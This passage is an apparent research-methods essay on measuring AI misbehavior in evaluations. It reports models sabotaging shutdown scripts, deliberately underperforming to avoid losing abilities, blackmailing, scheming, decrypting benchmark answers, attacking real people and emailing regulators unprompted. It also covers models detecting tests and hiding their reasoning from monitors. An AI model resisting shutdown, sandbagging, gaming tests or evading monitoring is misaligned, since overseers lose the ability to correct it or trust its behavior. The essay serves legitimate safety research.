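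OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction telling the models to allow themselves to be shut down, three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted, with or without the instruction.

There are at least three possible explanations. The instructions may have been ambiguous, since they included both finishing a task and shutting down. The model may put finishing a task ahead of other instructions, perhaps because its training rewarded doing so. Or it may value its own survival. Each explanation implies different results when someone edits the scenario.

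| Edit | Ambiguous instructions | Task comes first | Survival matters in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown has priority | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance continues |
| Request the shutdown after the task is finished | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Resistance continues |
| Warn that the model will never run again | No change | No change | Resistance increases |

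These predictions apply to a model driven entirely by one of the three. A model with a weak tendency toward self-preservation might still follow a firm instruction.

### Stating which instruction has priority

Schlatter and colleagues tried four clearer wordings, the strongest of which put shutdown above any other instruction. Resistance fell but often did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 47% of runs when told to "allow yourself to be shut down, even if you have not completed the task."

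Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, used its own wording and got a different result. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
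| Instruction that shutdown has priority | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested after the task is finished | 100% |

They ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each in the last three conditions, and both always complied.

Gemini looks more resistant in the first two figures than in Palisade's tests, but the two teams measured different behaviors. Palisade counted successful sabotage, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than proceeding directly with the shutdown, so a model that looked around first and then complied still counted as a failure. Perfect compliance is therefore stronger evidence under their measure than under Palisade's. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

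Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's clearer wordings in their own environment to find out why the teams' results differed. Those wordings again worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, so the wording explains at least part of the difference.

Besides setting a priority, they told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. They made both clarifications in the same edit, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

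BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small replication, used Palisade's code and measure. With Palisade's prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's own tests. It resisted in none of the 100 runs with prompts modeled on Google DeepMind's. This rules out the looser measure and the different environment as reasons for the perfect compliance. But the replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions at once, so it doesn't identify which change mattered either.

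A reader of Palisade's report tested the idea that the models behave as if they were still in training, with a hidden grader rewarding finished tasks. The reader rewrote the prompt to say that the model would earn points for the task unless a shutdown notice arrived, after which it would earn points only for shutting down. Resistance fell to 0 of 100 runs each for o3 and o4-mini, and 1 of 100 for codex-mini. The reader had adjusted the wording using o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the fairer test.

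That result fits a model that puts the task first, because the prompt makes shutting down part of the task. It also fits an explanation based on ambiguity, because the prompt leaves no doubt about what to do. The two explanations are hard to separate when the clearest way to state a priority is to redefine the task.

### Raising the stakes

Palisade's other edits seem to support self-preservation as the explanation. When Schlatter and colleagues warned each model that the computer held its only copy and that it would never run again if shut down, resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. Asking the models to let "the machine" be shut down, instead of "yourself," lowered resistance only in o3.

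But similar warnings had little or no effect once the prompt made the priority clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all complied when Rajamanoharan and Nanda told them they would be wiped. When Palisade's reader added a "never run again" line to the rewritten prompt, o4-mini resisted in 2 of 100 runs and o3 and codex-mini in none.

In percentage points, this is an interaction, because the warning matters much more when the priority is unclear. It is less certain that the models' sensitivity to the warning changed. Suppose clear instructions reduce the true rate of resistance to 0.02% and the warning triples it to 0.06%. A thousand runs in either condition would usually contain no resistance, so this floor effect could hide a real influence of the warning.

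Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models might have a mild preference for survival, but they argue that instructions have such a large effect in this environment that the environment can't provide good evidence of one. The warning is also ambiguous, because telling a model that it is about to disappear forever both raises the stakes and makes the scenario more dramatic. Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably recognized the version with this warning as fiction.

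In the discussion of the Google DeepMind analysis, a critic argued that it answered the wrong question. On this view, the worry is that a model will see that being shut down prevents it from finishing almost any task, and will act on that reasoning even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. An explicit instruction can override the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover. Someone replied that the experiment is evidence only of a model resisting one shutdown to finish one assigned task, not of a general tendency to seek survival.

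The test in which shutdown comes after the task doesn't settle this disagreement. Its result is evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, but a model that resists shutdown only to finish its work would also comply once the work was done. An experimenter would need to give the model clear instructions and a reason to expect future tasks, then see whether it resisted shutdown.

The evidence for each model is uneven:

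| Model | Resistance in Palisade's tests | With the clearest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 of 100 runs when not told to allow shutdown | 0 of 500 |
| o4-mini | 23.4% of 1,000 runs despite an instruction to allow it | 0 of 500, and 0 of 100 in the replication |
| codex-mini | 47% with one of the clearer wordings | 1 of 100, with a prompt partly adjusted on this model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None when told to allow shutdown | 0 of 1,000 |
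| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None when told to allow shutdown | Not part of these tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 | None in the first experiments | Not part of these tests |

For o3 and o4-mini, the wording of the instructions clearly determines most of the behavior in this environment. The evidence for codex-mini is similar but comes from fewer runs. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model can respond very differently to the same scenario, as the blackmail scores show.

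### What a clarifying edit changes

A related case shows how hard it is to clarify a prompt without changing anything else. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, studied models that deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test. The models saw a document stating that if they scored above 50%, they would not be deployed and would lose some of their abilities. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%.

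DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often quoted a sentence saying the developers wanted to find out whether it could be deployed. The model seemed to conclude that they wanted a low score. The researchers removed the sentence and made other changes. In one version, R1's rate fell to 4.2% and o3's fell to zero. The researchers concluded that confusion about what the user wanted fully explained the low scores.

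The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. One version of the edit labeled the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore. The other moved it to the end of a longer document, with a note that models were not meant to see it during the test. Both edits clarified what the user wanted but also made the consequences less prominent, which could have raised the score of a model with the goal of being deployed. Removing only the confusing sentence would be a cleaner test.

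*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a companion post, says that editing prompts and environments was the most effective way its researchers found to check a hypothesis. It also warns that it can be hard to know what an edit changes, and recommends combining several methods.

### Twelve features at once

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute randomized 12 features across 11 environments, three of them adapted from *Agentic Misalignment*, rather than editing a single scenario. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. The behavior they counted was usually milder than blackmail, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

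Six features were "strategic," meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. These included a stated goal, a conflict with people's goals, a threat to the AI, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misbehavior, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text.

The researchers' first drafts of the environments produced almost no misbehavior, so they too had to make revisions. To guard against circular analysis, they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and random combinations of features, rather than on the combination they thought most likely to cause misbehavior. This makes the revisions less likely to favor one value of a feature, although the environments remain unusually tempting.

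UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* drew the features independently and analyzed the results with logistic regression, as in the maze study. It found that stating a goal or introducing a conflict multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5. That would raise a 5% rate to 7.3%, or a 50% rate to 60%.

When these two features had a clear effect in a given model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. These results support the finding in *Agentic Misalignment* that conflicts and threats both increase misbehavior, but suggest that conflicts do so more reliably.

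To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much each improved the regression's fit to the data:

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

A is the improvement from the strategic features alone, B is the improvement from the other features alone, and C is the improvement from all 12. The strategic group's Shapley value is the average of A and C − B, and the result is this value as a share of C. For most models, the share was between 30% and 70%, but it depends on which features the researchers chose to include, so "about half" is not a general measure of how strategic models are.

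Two results complicate the idea that models misbehave to achieve something. First, whether the misbehavior would have worked made little difference to their behavior, though the researchers note that their scenarios conveyed this more subtly than they conveyed threats or conflicts. Second, goal conflict had its largest effects on the Claude 4.5 models, in a scenario where the user asks for an urgent email about a purchase. These models often failed to send it because they stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may be a sensible response to a tense situation.

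The regression also assumes that each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other features. If a threat matters only when instructions are unclear, the estimated effect of the threat will average over clear and unclear instructions.

### Explicit goals and small changes

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared conditions across 400 scenarios written by language models. With no assigned long-term goal and no pressure, the tested models schemed in 22–32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal, such as self-preservation or gaining influence, raised the rate to 74–81%, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference.

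The large effect of the goal is hard to interpret because a model that pursues a goal stated in its prompt is partly following instructions. Ruan and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when given a goal and a hint. This favors scenarios where a goal produces scheming, so it probably exaggerates the goal's effect.

False positives could also account for part of the 22–32% scheming rate in the condition without a goal or pressure. A language model judged which runs counted as scheming, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones. Its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it missed no cases of scheming, which is possible only if it labeled every run in the comparison as scheming. The comparison therefore shows that about one in six of those labels was wrong, but not how reliably the judge recognizes harmless runs.

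*Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman et al., 2026) found very little scheming, even when the environment gave agents strong incentives to scheme. Adding text that encouraged agents to pursue goals single-mindedly could produce high rates of scheming, but the behavior was fragile. In one case, removing a single tool reduced the rate from 59% to 3%.

Hopman and colleagues found that more oversight could unexpectedly increase scheming. In *SchemeArena*, telling three models that someone was monitoring their actions raised each model's scheming rate by about 5 points, though chance could explain any one of the increases. Järviniemi and colleagues found no consistent direction of effect across models and environments. Ruan and colleagues suggest that mentioning monitoring may draw attention to the conflict between the model and its overseers. If so, such a mention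 changes both the risk of being caught and what the scenario seems to be about. An experimenter could separate the two effects by mentioning monitoring in every version and varying only whether it covers the action in question.

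## Language agents that suspect a test

A mention of monitoring, a threat of replacement or an email about an affair can make a scenario look as if a researcher wrote it. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, then adding a threat affects its behavior both directly and by raising that suspicion. Moving the cheese in a maze did not have this second effect, because the maze agent had no concept of being tested.

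### How well models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to tell tests from real use from its tendency to raise the question unprompted and act on the answer. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured the ability to tell them apart by asking nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

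*EvalDetectBench* shows that these scores also depend on which questions the researcher asks and which model generated the transcripts. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same model different scores.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at recognizing tests than smaller ones. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from near zero to almost the level of American models within a few months.

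Recent models also consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

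A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 is stricter than counting how often the model considers this possibility. An investigator examines the network's internal activity during each audit, and a judge model scores whether test awareness shaped a substantive choice. It did in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness. The judge model can link a suspicion to a choice even when there is no evidence of whether the choice would have been different without the suspicion.

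### Runs that the model called real

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

These results do not show that suspicion prevents most of the blackmail, because the researchers did not choose the runs in which the model would be suspicious. A model that happens to read the emails closely may be more likely both to notice that they are contrived and to find an alternative to blackmail. Or a model already reasoning toward blackmail may then treat the scenario as real, because blackmail only makes sense if it is. In either case, a more convincing scenario would not necessarily raise the blackmail rate to 55%.

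A model's statements about its situation may also have little to do with its actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

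The belief that the targets were simulated probably made the attack more likely, if it had any effect here, whereas the blackmail figures suggest the opposite effect. Recognizing a test can also lead to cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model searching the web for hard-to-find facts recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

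### How suspicion can hide an effect

Suppose that suspicion does restrain a model. An invented example shows how much of a threat's effect it could hide.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model suspects a test | 20% | 50% |
| Bad act when it does not suspect a test | 10% | 60% |
| Bad act when it suspects a test | 0% | 0% |
| Bad act across all runs | 8% | 30% |

The last row combines the others. Without the threat, the model suspects nothing in 80% of runs and commits the bad act in 10% of those, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. With the threat, those figures are 50% and 60%, so the overall rate is 0.5 × 60% = 30%. The threat adds 50 points when the model suspects nothing, but the experimenter observes an increase of 22 points.

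Part of the shortfall arose because the agent suspected a test in a fifth of runs even without the threat. If the threat had left suspicion at 20%, the rate would have risen from 8% to 0.8 × 60% = 48%, an increase of 40 points. The extra suspicion reduced that increase by 18 points.

By the same arithmetic, if the model suspected a test in 96% of runs with or without the threat, the effect would shrink to 0.04 × 50 = 2 points, which an experimenter could easily mistake for no effect.

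All of this assumes that suspicion causes the restraint. Suppose instead that in some runs the model reads carefully, which makes it both notice the test and refuse the bad act, and that a threat makes careful reading more common. The table would look the same. But if the experimenter made the scenario perfectly convincing, the model would still refuse in the careful runs, so the rate of the bad act with the threat would stay at 30% rather than rise to 60%, as it would if suspicion were the cause.

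Discarding the suspicious runs does not show whether suspicion affects the agent's behavior. Suspicion is partly an effect of the threat, so it fails the second condition of the back-door criterion, introduced with the T-maze experiment. Because the threat makes some runs suspicious, the unsuspecting runs with a threat may differ from those without one in other ways too. To find out whether suspicion matters, researchers have to vary it themselves.

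### Making the scenario more realistic

Many safety tests now use Petri, a program in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while another model responds. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make these scenarios harder to recognize as tests. At every step, the auditor wrote four candidate actions. A copy of the model under test criticized each one, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy picked the version that looked most like real use.

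To measure realism, they showed the model an audit transcript alongside one from real use and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time.

| Model | Audits that seemed more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

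The same model helped write the audits and rated their realism, so the improvement might partly reflect its own biases. But the audited models also voiced less suspicion, according to separate judge models. The decrease was less clear for GPT-5.5, which had voiced little to begin with.

Misbehavior rose in three of the models and fell in GPT-5.5. The researchers could not attribute these changes to suspicion alone, because the revisions had also made every model's audits longer, more gradual, less overt and further from the intended test.

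GPT-5.5's misbehavior in the original audits was largely drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the available channels instead. Its behavior therefore improved at least partly because the situation was different.

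Sonnet 4.6 changed in the opposite direction. In the original audits, the harmful request was usually open, and the model refused. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work or built up slowly, and the model often went along after noting the problem in its reasoning. The transcripts suggest that Sonnet behaved worse in the realistic audits because it resists blatant requests better than subtle ones, rather than because it no longer suspected a test. The totals alone would not distinguish these two explanations.

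Ahlqvist and colleagues isolated one cause by substituting one model for another. GPT-5.5's audits strayed from their intended purpose much faster than the others when it served as the model under test, the critic and the judge that chose between versions. They then put Opus 4.8 into one role at a time, and the audits kept to their purpose again only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. The comparison used only ten audits, but the critiques themselves support the result. Opus 4.8 took the purpose of the test into account in 49% of its critiques, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.5.

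### Suspicion from the task and from the setup

Coding agents normally run inside a program that supplies their instructions, tool descriptions and reminders. A simulated version may get these details wrong, which can reveal the test even if the scenario's plot does not. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran coding audits inside real programs of this kind, such as Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 then rated the audit as more realistic 21% of the time, up from 9%. For the other four models, the figure stayed at 3% or below, so they must have been relying mainly on other cues. Combining the real program with the revised actions worked better than either change alone.

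*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to tell whether the task or the setup makes a model suspect a test. The researchers collected real tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code and wrote other tasks that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage research. They ran both kinds in the standard Petri setup and an improved one. If a real task makes the model suspicious in the standard setup but not in the improved one, the setup is responsible. If a sabotage task makes it suspicious in both, the task is probably responsible.

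The distinction matters because a task that makes the model suspect a test may do the same in real use. In the invented example, suppose that a real threat of replacement would also make the model suspect a test half the time. The 22-point effect would then correctly predict the effect in real use, and removing the suspicion from the experiment would make the prediction less accurate. The 50-point figure would still describe how the model responds when it believes the threat is real.

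Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, identifies some of the tasks that arouse suspicion, including scenarios in which an agent faces shutdown and might try to preserve itself, has a great deal of autonomy when the stakes are high, or finds unethical or dangerous information during routine work. The blackmail scenario contains all three elements. Removing the threat of replacement from such a scenario might therefore also remove one of the main signs that it is a test.

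Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others. This is weak evidence against a large effect of suspicion, because the scenarios differ both in how suspicious they look and in what they tempt the model to do.

### Telling the model that it is in a test

An experimenter can also leave the scenario unchanged and add a sentence about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind in an environment designed to tempt models to cheat. The added sentence described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

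This is an intervention, so the line caused the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, but it is less clear that the model's suspicion of a test did. The line also states what the benchmark measures, which hints that how the model reaches the answer will count. peralice, who tested only the most telling of several changes from an earlier post, calls the work tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a different task, where it could exploit flaws in the scoring and there was no line about testing to remove.

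In an OpenAI experiment, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change how often they responded well, but telling them what the evaluation was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

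Hsu and Arnesen also compared the agents' behavior in tests and in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what people usually fear. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent that believes a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect when working for a customer.

The experiment does not prove that wrong guesses explain the gap. Telling an agent that a test concerns respect for restrictions is close to instructing it to respect them, and the shutdown experiments showed how strongly a clear instruction can change behavior. The real situations were also comparable to the tests but not identical, so some other difference may contribute. Still, the result suggests that sorting runs only by whether the model suspected a test, as the invented example did, is too simple. The model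 may behave quite differently in two runs where it suspects a test if it guesses a different purpose in each.

### Suppressing the internal signal

Researchers can avoid the side effects of rewriting a prompt by altering the network's internal activity instead, much as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese signal.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began with matched pairs of prompts. In one set of pairs, the first prompt described an agent that recognizes it is being tested and the second described an agent that does not. Subtracting the network's activity on the second from its activity on the first gives a vector, v, that should represent test awareness. During an audit, the researchers subtracted a small amount of this vector from the network's activity h at every layer:

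h′ = h − 0.1 × v

A strength of 1 would have made the change as large as the typical activity in the middle of the network. The researchers chose 0.1 because stronger edits began to produce garbled or odd text. They built a second vector from prompts about whether anyone monitors the model's outputs, and a third from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed.

Subtracting any vector might disrupt the model, so the researchers also tried control vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If disruption alone made the model misbehave, the control vectors should have had the same effect.

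Suppressing the three test-related vectors made the model voice less suspicion and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping people with harmful requests. Following harmful instructions from the system's operator and deceiving users increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The edits had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unedited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

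Anthropic reports that the results were in line with those for previous models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes interventions in both directions. Removing test awareness increased covert harmful behavior, and adding it decreased such behavior. Because the effect reversed with the intervention, it is harder to dismiss as damage to the model.

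The control vectors rule out general disruption, but they don't show that v represents only test awareness. Prompts about recognizing a test may also involve doubting what other people say, and that doubt is useful to a model deciding whether to help a stranger with something dangerous. Weakening it could make the model more trusting of users as well as less suspicious of the scenario. The largest effect was on cooperation with harmful requests, which fits this possibility. A control vector from prompts about doubting a customer's story, with no mention of tests, would help separate distrust of users from suspicion of a test.

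The small effect on self-preservation is relevant to the blackmail dispute. If test awareness were hiding a strong drive for survival, suppressing that awareness should have revealed more of the drive. The edit was weak, however, and may have left much of the awareness in place, so the result is evidence against a large hidden effect but does not rule one out.

### Suspicion that the model never mentions

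These experiments all need a way to tell whether the model suspects a test, and the easiest is to read what it writes. That method may be becoming less reliable. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but it said it was aware of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

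The experimenter's edits can also affect what the model writes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they were told about a monitor, 凤凰网 reports. If an experimenter adds a sentence about monitoring and then counts mentions of testing, the count may fall because the model is writing less, even if it is more suspicious than before.

Anthropic looked for unstated suspicion in Mythos Preview with an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns a network's internal activity into a short text description. In one audit, a simulated user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium from an illegal market. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, but the verbalizer's output described the conversation as a safety evaluation with a manipulative user.

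In audits that did not openly mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some sign of evaluation awareness, and in most of these the model did not voice it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding work inside the company and found signs of awareness in seven. The coding work differed from the audits in setting, but it also usually had lower stakes, and Anthropic notes that real situations with higher stakes might also arouse more suspicion.

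The tools for reading a network's activity are imperfect. The researchers also built a probe for test awareness, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The probe may partly be detecting a difference in how people write the two kinds of prompt, and, as in the Craftax experiment, the model may not use what the probe detects.

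The common practice of discarding runs in which the model mentions a test also fails when the model suspects a test without saying so. Suppose that in the invented example the model mentions its suspicion in only a fifth of the runs in which it has one. Without the threat, the researcher discards 4% of the runs, and the bad act occurs in 8/96 = 8.3% of the rest. With the threat, the researcher discards 10%, and the bad act occurs in 30/90 = 33.3% of the rest. The apparent effect of the threat rises from 22 points to 25, which is still only half the effect in runs where the model suspects nothing, and in every remaining transcript the model appears to take the scenario as real.

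## What it takes to apply these methods to language agents at scale

In the invented example, the threat raises the rate of a bad act from 8% to 30%. That effect is easy to detect, since 46 runs with the threat and 46 without it are usually enough. But many effects are smaller, many bad acts are rarer, and researchers usually have more than one feature to test.

### How many runs a comparison needs

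To compare two conditions, a researcher needs roughly this many runs of each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of the behavior. The constant 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance (the chance of reporting a difference when the rates are equal) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference when the rates differ).

Detecting a doubling in how often an agent shows a behavior takes about 200 runs per condition if the rate rises from 10% to 20%, but about 2,300 if it rises from 1% to 2%. With 20 runs per condition, the number Lynch and colleagues made with each model in their simulated AI laboratory, a researcher could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the new rate was at least 47%.

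Detecting an interaction between two features takes more runs than detecting the effect of one. Suppose a threat doubles the rate of a behavior from 10% to 20%, but only when the instructions are unclear. Confirming the increase under unclear instructions takes about 400 runs. Confirming that the effect depends on the instructions takes about 1,350, or roughly 340 for each of the four combinations of threat and instructions.

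Long tasks make this many runs expensive. Failed runs in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark based on simulated office work, averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If an agent rereads its growing transcript before every step, such a run takes in about 470,000 tokens. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $5 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Opus models. At that price, the input for one run costs about $2.40, without any discount for repeated text. Telling a 10% rate from a 20% rate would then cost about $950, and telling 1% from 2% about $11,000.

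### Ten features without 1,024 scenarios

Ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations. If a program draws the features independently, as on the randomized shopping pages, about half of the runs have each value of each feature, so 400 runs provide about 200 per value for all ten comparisons. Changing one feature at a time would take 11 conditions of 200 runs each, or 2,200 runs. Either way, ten tests at 5% significance have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so researchers should set a stricter threshold or repeat any surprising result.

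When runs are short, researchers can test every combination of the factors they vary. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked four models whether they wanted to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. The study combined five settings, three probabilities of a problem, four severities, five inspection costs and three ways of presenting the evidence to make 900 scenarios. Each model ran each scenario five times, for a total of 18,000 decisions.

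Stories are harder to combine, because someone has to check that each version makes sense. A fractional design uses a chosen subset of the combinations. Here is one for the delivery robot, with a third feature, the color of its parcel, that has no effect on collisions:

| Light | Floor | Parcel | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Dry | Red | 5% |
| Dim | Dry | Blue | 10% |
| Bright | Wet | Blue | 10% |
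| Dim | Wet | Red | 80% |

Four setups replace eight, and each value appears twice. The robot's collision rate averages 42.5% with a red parcel and 10% with a blue one, so red seems to add 32.5 points. But the interaction between light and floor causes all of this difference, a mix-up statisticians call aliasing.

A larger subset reduces the problem. With ten features, 32 well-chosen combinations keep the main effects separate from all interactions between two features, and 128 also keep those interactions separate from one another. Both figures hold if interactions among three or more features are negligible. Using a subset reduces the number of scenarios to write and check but not the number of runs, since 32 scenarios still need 12 or 13 runs each to reach 400.

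### When rewording changes the answer

Even an edit that should make no difference can change what a model does. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

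Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions it answered inconsistently. More runs average out the inconsistency but not the consistent failures. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three 11 times in total. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so ordinary text probably causes fewer errors. Still, comparing one story that contains a threat with one that doesn't may measure the effect of the wording rather than of the threat.

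The remedy is to write several versions of each condition. Runs that share a wording tend to agree with each other, so they provide less information than their number suggests:

effective runs = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of runs, m is the number per wording, and ρ is the correlation between runs with the same wording. If ρ is 0.1, 200 runs of one wording give about as much information as 10 independent runs, while 200 runs split evenly across ten wordings give about as much as 69.

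For CoinRun, researchers used Procgen's seeds to generate thousands of different layouts in which they moved the coin. A language model can produce rewordings almost as easily, but someone has to confirm that they mean the same thing. Matched seeds work less well for models on a provider's servers, so experimenters usually need the full number of runs.

### Searching a long list of differences

All these designs start from a list of features, which can be long because two scenarios may differ in dozens of sentences. Delta debugging can shorten the list. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed it for software. According to *DDOR* (2026), its original purpose was to find which difference between a working run and a failing one caused the failure.

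Suppose that a scenario which makes an agent misbehave differs from a harmless one in eight ways, and that differences 3 and 6 cause the misbehavior only in combination. The search goes like this:

1. Test differences 1–4 alone, then 5–8 alone. The agent behaves well both times.
2. Divide the differences into pairs and test each pair alone. The agent still behaves well.
3. Leave out one pair at a time. The misbehavior persists without 1 and 2, and also without 7 and 8, so discard all four.
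4. Leave out single differences. The misbehavior persists without 4 and without 5, so discard them.

Removing either 3 or 6 now stops the misbehavior, so the search ends. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element stops the misbehavior.

The method can therefore find causes that work only together, but it has more trouble when any one of several causes is enough. If either 3 or 6 were enough on its own, the first test would reproduce the misbehavior with 1–4, and the search would discard 6 without testing it. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the descriptions of an agent's skills, states another assumption, that adding elements never switches the result off. An instruction to allow shutdown violates this assumption because it can suppress behavior that the rest of the prompt produces.

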